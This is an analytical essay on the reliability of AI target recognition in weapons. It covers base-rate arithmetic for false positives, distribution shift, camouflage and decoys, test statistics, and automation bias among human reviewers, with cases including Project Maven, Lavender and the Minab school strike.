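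Most image-based target recognition uses a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that turn pixels into scores. Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it "tank", "truck" or "radar". The network predicts the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little each time to reduce the errors. Developers hold back some of the labelled images from training and use them to measure how well the network works. If those images come from the same flights, cameras and seasons as the training images, a good result shows only that the network works on images similar to those it was trained on.

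In use, the model takes in a camera frame and produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The target profile determines which of these the weapon may attack. For example, it might allow attacks on anything labelled "tank" with a score above 0.8 inside a certain district. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a lower one finds more tanks but also flags more tractors as tanks.

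The score measures resemblance to the training images, not the probability that the object is a lawful target. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, similarly says that the software in current drones compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

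The operator may see very little of this. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition programme, grew out of a demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. A dot shows an analyst where to look but not how reliable the detection is. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires screens and controls that trained operators readily understand, that make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and that give feedback on "system status". It also requires training in the system's limitations. But its interface rules don't require designers to show how often similar flags have been wrong in similar weather. An operator who sees "tank, 0.91" over a foggy town may not know whether such flags are right nine times in ten or one time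 in four.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and runs Maven's image recognition, has begun to work on this. In August 2024 it announced a pilot scheme to accredit recognition models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said positive identification decides whether the country has to apologise. The agency has since written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The criteria include a standard model card, a short document that typically describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. The card could give operators the information that the dot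 leaves out, if it reaches them and covers the conditions they are in.

Speed is easier to measure. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's head says the best measure of its year is how fast it runs images through the models, and that delays fell by 80 percent in a year. Faster detections help analysts, but the 80 percent figure doesn't measure whether the detections are correct.

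### Most flags can be wrong when nothing has broken

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. In tests, its software found 90 percent of targets and wrongly flagged 5 percent of everything else. At those rates, it flags 18 of the 20 targets and 49 of the other 980 objects, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 percent, are correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

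Here p is the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Testers can measure d and f on a range, but p depends on where the weapon goes. It is easy to overlook p because "finds 90 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent" sounds like a complete description of the weapon's performance.

| Situation, for 1,000 objects | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
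|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets, error rates as tested | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 targets, false positive rate rises to 15% | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| The same, and camouflage halves detection | 9 | 147 | 6% |
| 20 targets, stricter threshold (finds 60%, wrongly flags 1%) | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 900 targets, error rates as tested | 810 | 5 | 99% |

The last row could be a ship's gun facing fast, low-flying objects far out at sea. Its software has the same error rates as in the first row but is almost always right, because nearly everything it detects is a missile. Over a town, false positives outnumber correct flags. To make nine flags in ten correct while still finding 18 targets, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Setting a stricter threshold is easier, but the weapon then misses eight of the 20 targets, and a commander whose troops are under fire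 from those eight may ask for the old setting back.

Accuracy is an especially misleading figure. In the first row, the software classifies 949 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate on the same objects.

One of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 was a false positive of this kind. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how the system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the American crew fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing both airmen. A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including the way Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing. The base rate probably contributed too. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in that war and Iraq fired very few missiles,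 so even a rare misclassification was likely to happen at some point.

### When the conditions change

The table's jump from 5 to 15 percent is invented, but measured drops in accuracy have been larger. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first worked with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. The 90 percent in the title of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the confidence the program reported while getting about three in four answers wrong, not an earlier test result.

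Under distribution shift, the operator often sees high scores even though the view is unlike the training images. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high scores to the right labels on those images, but does nothing to lower the scores when the view is unfamiliar. Engineers can check whether nine in ten of the flags scored 0.9 are correct, and rescale the scores if they aren't. But they have to use some set of images for the check, and the same problem returns when the weapon meets images unlike those.

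Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not want the Air Force to give up on the technology. The 25 percent result came from one test of one experimental program, so it shows how far performance can fall, but not how far it usually does. More varied data would help, but it is hard to get. A company building driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but weapons developers cannot do the same with a Chinese missile launcher. They partly fill the gap with synthetic images made from real ones.

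Project Maven has a longer record, over which its performance has dropped and recovered. Its first users, special operators in Somalia in 2017, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it useful at times, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections in that period were wrong.

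When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the American team gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight. The retrained models soon began to find vehicles in the long Russian column outside Kyiv. On the busiest day, the Americans used Maven to pass the Ukrainians 267 possible targets.

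According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven made correct identifications roughly 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports that Maven's models have since improved to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it doesn't break that claim down by weather or terrain. A supervisor looking at a snowy field needs the figure for snow, which the 2024 data suggest may be half the average.

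Recognising targets on board a drone is harder than recognising them in a command centre. The US military trained Maven's algorithms on many images of Chinese ships for use on drones in the Pacific, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But as of March 2026, Manson said, automatic target recognition had not succeeded on those drones. Some of the causes were mundane, such as late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting one model to many types of drone.

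People in the programme also told Manson that planners would accept more error at sea than in a city. If the navy declares a box of ocean a war zone and civilian ships have had time to leave, nearly everything left in it is hostile, so software that can only detect that something is there may be good enough. This argument works only if the civilian ships have left, because such software could not distinguish a fishing boat with a broken radio from a hostile target.

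### When the enemy changes the picture

Soldiers, unlike snow, adapt to a camera. DARPA trained a detector to spot people approaching a squad by having marines walk around it for six days. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the sensor without being noticed, and it detected none of them, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned what a walking person looks like, so it missed a moving box that even a bored sentry would have noticed.

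Paul Scharre, whose book tells the story, said in 2023 that the result no longer reflected what AI could do, and detectors have improved much since. Adding somersaults to the training data would fix that failure. But in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an opponent looks for whatever the tests missed. The marines found these tricks in about a day, and a real enemy has months and a much stronger motive.

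Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets in the war in Ukraine because the rest are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but a company that sells such drones has no reason to understate their performance. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

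Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, but decoys, which both armies use, cause false positives. A decoy only has to copy what the sensor detects, such as an outline or a patch of heat, so it can cost far less than the drone that hits it. Hitting a decoy wastes the drone and, if the decoy is next to a house, may also kill the people inside.

Camouflage and decoys also make the threshold harder to set. Camouflage lowers the scores of real vehicles and decoys are made to score high, so a unit that lowers its threshold to catch hidden tanks will attack more decoys and tractors. After a few months of facing both, the threshold that looked best on the test images may be a poor choice.

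On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the debris showed the drone had chosen its target itself using an AI system. This finding does not establish whether the software mistook something at the station for a military vehicle or the people who wrote the target profile meant it to hit places like this. Only the first would be a false positive in the engineer's sense, because in the second case the weapon would have done what its owners wanted.

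One expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to stay involved for some time, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. The expert says the operator first guides the drone to the target's area, and the drone then searches on its own. This makes each flag more likely to be correct, even though the software is the same. If the operator's knowledge narrows the search from 1,000 objects with 20 targets to 40 objects with the same 20, the drone would flag 18 targets correctly and one other object wrongly, at the error rates in the first row of the table.

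### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose engineers run a weapon 300 times and it never attacks the wrong thing. How bad could it still be? If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So either the true rate is below about 1 percent or the engineers had the sort of luck that comes one time in twenty. Statisticians call this a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For n clean trials, the upper limit p comes from:

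(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By this approximation, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. Even that standard isn't very strict in a large war. At Ukraine's rate of drone hits in October 2026, one wrong attack in every 10,000 would have meant about 25 that month.

No one will fly 30,000 live missions to test a drone, so most of the trials have to take place in simulation. The Department of Defense tells its testers to check software changes with modelling and simulation whenever feasible. This is sensible, but the results then hold for conditions like those in the simulator, which contains only what its programmers thought to include.

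The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the next. If the 300 flights were spread evenly over ten sites, and the site alone determined whether the weapon failed, thirty flights over one site would provide no more evidence than one. The engineers would then have only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. Real tests fall between these two cases, so a report that gives the number of flights without the number of places, seasons and types of target may greatly overstate the evidence.

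It takes far fewer trials to show that a weapon is bad. With no detections in eight attempts, the same formula puts the DARPA detector's success rate against that sort of trick below about 31 percent. The true bound is somewhat higher, because some of the marines moved in pairs and their attempts were not independent. For a fixed budget, testers will probably learn more by paying clever people to fool the weapon for a week than by repeating the standard course another thousand times. They won't get a neat failure rate, because the tricks are not a random sample.

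The 95 percent confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for a season or an enemy that was missing from the tests.

### Predictable on average

The UN institute UNIDIR has published two studies on this problem by Arthur Holland Michel. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) covers two properties widely considered vital in military AI, predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. The study examines how much of each property a weapon needs in a given use, and how anyone could ensure that it has them.

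"Predictable" can mean that a weapon keeps the success rate it had in testing, or that somebody can say what it will do to the next object it sees. A die is predictable only in the first sense. Over 6,000 rolls, about a thousand will be sixes, but nobody can predict the next roll. A steady rate may be enough for a procurement official, but a supervisor has to judge a particular truck, and a false positive rate of 5 percent does not show which trucks the weapon has misidentified. A weapon in an open environment is also less predictable than a die because its success rate can change.

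Operators could predict some of the weapon's behaviour in untested situations if they understood how its software recognises targets. If they know that it relies heavily on the gun barrel to recognise a tank, they can guess that a lorry carrying pipes will cause trouble. But the numbers inside a neural network aren't labelled "barrel" or "track". Engineers can work out which parts of an image raised a score, and this exposes some flaws before the weapon is fielded. Operators who have only seconds to decide won't do that analysis, so they depend on being told about the flaws in training.

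Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing, and that they will have failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* likewise says that designers have to accept that there will be errors without knowing exactly what they will be. This seems right about individual failures, but many kinds of failure are foreseeable. Testers can predict that a detector trained on one camera angle will struggle with another and that snow will cause trouble, so a weapon that fails for those reasons has been badly tested.

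Some failures never show up in tests of recognition. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that US Central Command had worked from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, which stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. If so, the missile worked, and the error was in the coordinates it received. A test that starts with a correct target cannot find that error.

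### Updating the weapon, and testing it again

Testing is still worthwhile, since the alternative is to discover the failures in combat. The best case for autonomous weapons combines testing with fast updates. No one can foresee every problem, the argument goes, but a team that notices one on Monday can retrain the model by Tuesday, as Maven's team did in Ukraine. The corrected model can go to every drone at once, whereas people need months to learn a new enemy's vehicles, and each person has to learn them separately.

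US policy largely follows this approach. The Department of Defense requires testing against "adaptive adversaries" and proof that the software can be reprogrammed quickly when someone discovers unintended behaviour. After a weapon enters service, its owners have to watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests. Weapons that needed senior approval need it again if their algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. The policy also defines "failure" broadly enough to cover decoys and unanticipated situations, so a contractor can't excuse a wrong attack by blaming enemy deception. It requires only that risk be "acceptable", not as low as possible, and officials have to use the sort of evidence described above to decide what is acceptable.

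An update produces a weapon nobody has tested. Retraining a model on snow can make it worse in summer, so 30,000 error-free trials of last week's version are only indirect evidence about this week's. Engineers can keep a library of old cases and run every new version through it overnight. That is probably the most anyone can do with weekly updates, but it catches only known mistakes that return, not new kinds of mistakes.

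Defenders also say that the machine should be compared with people, not with perfection. In 2024, the people Maven was compared with were wrong about one time in six. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". By the Pentagon's own figures, Maven was worse in 2024, although NGA's statement suggests that it has since caught up. But even if people and machines have the same average error rate, their errors can follow different patterns. A hundred drones running the same model will all make the same mistake about an unusual truck on the same morning, before anyone has had time to update them, whereas a hundred analysts make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch.

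Updates also depend on somebody finding out what went wrong. If a drone hits a tractor it has mistaken for a tank, it records a destroyed tank. Someone has to check the wreckage or the footage and correct the entry, or the mistake may go back into the training data as a success. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut the team that assessed civilian casualties for Central Command from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. That leaves fewer people who could measure the false positive rate in the field.

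### Ten days for a legal review

Governments are also under pressure to test less, or at least to wait less for the results. On September 28, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems at military bases and other domestic sites, after a rise in unauthorised drone flights over these sites. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memo requires officials to treat delay in approving such systems as an operational risk. Many counter-drone systems are jammers or sensors rather than autonomous weapons, but the approval process covers both.

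Under the memo, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk", so that troops can use a system while the longer paperwork continues. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, they must also reuse test results that another service or agency has already accepted, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews of the weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not change the rules on using these systems or authorise compromises on public safety.

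There is a reasonable case for this. Waiting is risky when drones are already overhead, and a second service learns little by repeating the first one's tests on the same range. A joint task force will keep the shared test data and hazard assessments, which could give reviewers more evidence than any one service has. The intended target is a small uncrewed aircraft, so a false positive will often destroy a hobbyist's drone and hurt nobody. But a falling interceptor can injure people on the ground, and a light aircraft that strays near a base could be mistaken for a target.

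Reusing test results is safe when the new site resembles the old one. A system might perform well at a desert base, where almost anything small in the sky is an intruder. Beside a suburb full of birds and delivery drones, it could have the same error rates and still raise mostly false alarms. On paper, neither the system nor its use would have changed. A busy official may therefore prefer not to ask whether the new location counts as a "material change", even though the answer is important.

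The memo also makes refusal more trouble than approval. An official who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester tells the Secretary's office. A corrected version dated November 5 has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Commanders are still supposed to weigh the risk of inaction against the risk of using the system. But the consequences of a hasty approval may take years to appear, if ever, while a late approval shows up in a log within weeks.

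These ordinary reviews matter more here than for most autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense requires senior approval for other autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised ones that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as drones. For an autonomous gun guarding an airfield, testing and the safety and legal reviews are therefore most of the checks before it first fires. In ten days, a lawyer can read a report of 300 clean trials in the desert, but cannot arrange new trials beside the suburb.

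## Approving strikes one at a time

If tests can't establish how often a weapon will choose the wrong target in a particular town, the obvious safeguard is to have a person check each target before the weapon attacks it. In June 2026 the Pentagon said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The protection a human check gives depends on how many wrong targets the person catches.

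Take again the drone that passes over 1,000 objects and flags 67 of them, of which 18 are lawful targets and 49 are not. Suppose a reviewer looks at every flag, catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of the right ones. The drone then makes about 16 right strikes and 20 wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the wrong flags, about 5 wrong strikes remain. The general formula is:

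share of approved strikes that are right = R(1 − r) / (R(1 − r) + W(1 − c))

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong flags, c is the share of wrong flags the reviewer catches, and r is the share of right flags the reviewer rejects.

| Review of the 67 flags | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| One reviewer, catches 60% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| Two such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | 15 | 8 | 65% |
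| One reviewer, catches 90% | 16 | 5 | 77% |

Even the weaker reviewer prevents 29 wrong strikes. But more than half of the strikes this person approves are wrong, and people probably don't imagine that when they hear that a human approves every strike. For nine in ten approved strikes to be right, the reviewer would have to catch about 96 percent of the wrong flags.

### What the reviewer has to go on

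A reviewer often has only the picture that the software used, with the software's label added. If fog made a tractor look like a tank to the software, the tractor may well look like a tank to the reviewer too. Reviewers will catch some errors at a glance, such as a haystack labeled as a vehicle, but to catch the rest they need information that the software didn't have. That could come from a second sensor, an older photograph of the same place, a map of schools and hospitals, a call to a nearby unit, or ten minutes of watching what the people around the vehicle do.

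The same applies to adding a second reviewer. The third row of the table assumes that the second person catches 60 percent of whatever the first one missed. If both look at the same blurred frame, they will tend to mistake the same tractors for targets, and the second review may prevent few additional errors.

Independent checks take time. One person can get through all 67 flags in about 22 minutes at 20 seconds each, but needs more than five and a half hours at five minutes each, by which time many of the vehicles will have moved. The reviewer may also have a commander waiting, or troops under fire from whatever is in the box. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany fighter jets, describes a pilot who receives a list of targets from such a drone in the middle of a fight and may not notice in the rush that one of them is a civilian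 aircraft.

### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong alert or recommendation.

In the classic experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required watching a set of gauges. Everyone could see the gauges, which were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and it was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed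 the aid about 65 percent of the time.

Experience didn't prevent such errors among professional pilots in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and others had published the year before. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to time-critical targeting in a 2004 review that discussed software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. She advised against high levels of automation in military command because the constraints keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

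*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to approving a strike. The first study had 135 participants. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight grey images of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its own answer. The participant could change their answer and then chose whether to fire a missile.

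The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants half the time whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

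This result is less damning than it sounds. Participants rated their initial confidence at only 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who didn't. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should switch when a partner who is right 85 percent of the time disagrees, provided the two make their mistakes independently. The participants went wrong because they assumed the robot was competent, and they couldn't find out otherwise because they never learned which of their answers had been right. The robot told them it was fallible, but that didn't help them work out how often it was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues also say they did not design the task to model real military procedures.

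A real reviewer may be in much the same position. An operator who approves a strike on a vehicle 40 kilometres away and moves on to the next strike often won't find out what was in the vehicle.

### Are soldiers different?

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on this subject, with 9,000 adults from nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each respondent identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers had described the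 adviser as highly competent.

If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course in AI could make operators worse, by moving them from distrust to overconfidence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. According to the paper, this is because West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI, and because the cadets expect to use such systems in combat.

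This is encouraging, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets took the survey in May 2025, more than a year after the study of the public had come out, and in that time many people became more familiar with AI. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. They spent a median of 12 minutes on it, in no danger and with nobody waiting for their approval. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the training caused the difference.

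Other research also points to weaker automation bias among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had every reason to finish fast. This suggests that much of the bias in the literature comes from people who had no incentive to check. A soldier approving strikes has a strong moral reason to check, but one with a long queue also has a reason to hurry, as the online workers did.

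Sometimes people make the opposite mistake and reject software output that is correct, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Distrusting the software by default would therefore not be safe either, and an approver needs to know when to believe it.

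Two changes seem to help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment that students made fewer errors when told they would have to account for their accuracy. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty and were given wrong advice by what they believed was an AI system. They were more accurate if they had to commit to a judgment before seeing the advice. A targeting interface could likewise show the image first, and the label "tank" only after the reviewer has written down what is there. This would slow each approval and rule out the usual design, in which the software draws a box to show the reviewer where to look.

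Rest also matters. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for underwater threats, tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. People relied on the software's cues to a reasonable degree whether they were tired or alert, but the cues did not improve detection when participants were alert.

Better software can also make the reviewer less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review, which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an upgrade cuts the drone's wrong flags from 49 to 25, but the reviewer, who has come to trust it, now catches 20 percent of them instead of 60. The drone would still make 20 wrong strikes, about as many as before the upgrade.

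### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a report on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The report was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that about 10 percent were errors, and then allowed staff to use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

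The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. No published records confirm or refute the 20-second figure, which remains an allegation by people who say they did the work.

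If the allegation is true, what the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only if the software has selected a woman or a child. It does not catch the error when the software selects a man because he shares a fighter's name or has been given a fighter's old phone. Officers could miss nearly all of the 10 percent, even if they spent an hour on the same check.

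If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, much of the decision was made before anyone reviewed an individual strike. A commander who accepts a list with one wrong name in ten has accepted about 100 wrong names per thousand. Each reviewer would then be looking for errors that their superiors had already judged tolerable.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI in targeting on a large scale in its war with Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. US forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, an Army corps using the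 system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplies for the system. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. If Military Times is right, reviewers may read an argument for a strike before forming a view of the target. In the Spanish experiment, that order made people less accurate.

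The school in Minab was among the first day's targets. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the rest of the site. A playground and separate entrances were visible from above. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The targeting database continued to list the site as military.

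So the original error was human. US officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources also blamed people. A fixed site like this one would normally have been on a list prepared long in advance, and human reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. No public evidence shows that software proposed the school as a target or decided to attack it.

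Bloomberg, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, reported that investigators found over-reliance on AI had contributed to the failure to catch the error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays the details. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to pick out old or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

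CNN's sources give a different account in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They say the military's databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes.

The staff in Bloomberg's account made an error of omission, because they took the absence of an alert as a sign that all was well. In CNN's account, the commanders had an alert and overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different people and possibly different software, but they call for different remedies. Training in the limits of Maven might have helped the staff, but it would have done little to stop commanders who already knew the intelligence was old.

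The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. For months, officials had described the report as nearly complete, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public therefore doesn't know who approved this target, how long that person spent on it, or whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge how much the final approver could have done.

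### Rubber stamp or short staff?

Critics of AI-assisted targeting say that at this speed approval becomes a formality. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure and means there will be mistakes. On this view, a force buys such a system to strike faster, and it would lose that speed if operators took long enough to review each target properly.

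The reply is that commanders chose the speed and the staffing, and can choose differently. The cuts to the civilian harm teams, which had left Central Command with one person, were such a choice. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* describes how these teams also help to check that targets are military and to list places not to strike, such as schools. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have 86 seconds for each. With 125 people, every target could get an hour of review in one eight-hour shift, and that is a small fraction of the 2,000 people the targeting cell needed in 2003. Qualified analysts are scarce, but a rich country preparing for a war could find 125.

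Minab fits this reply well. The building had been there for years, so reviewers could have checked it a week before the war, and according to Albergotti a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The reasons for speed on the first day, that surprise helps and mobile launchers have not yet scattered, hardly apply to a naval compound. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly saying that the list of targets had mostly run out, so the campaign could probably have taken an extra day to check the fixed sites on its first list.

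The reply is weaker for other kinds of target. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and most of them still deferred to a robot whose answers were guesses. More time didn't help because there was nothing new to look at. It wouldn't help a reviewer with an unclear picture of a possible tank either, unless a second drone can fly over or somebody on the ground can see the vehicle. And if the vehicle is firing, waiting carries a risk that it didn't carry at Minab.

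Approval can therefore be a serious check when the target stays put and the reviewer has a separate source of information and time to use it. Armed forces could create those conditions for a large share of planned strikes. It is doubtful that they will, because when software saves an hour of analysis, commanders can use that hour to check targets or to work on more of them, and only working on more raises the number struck. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing procedures. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

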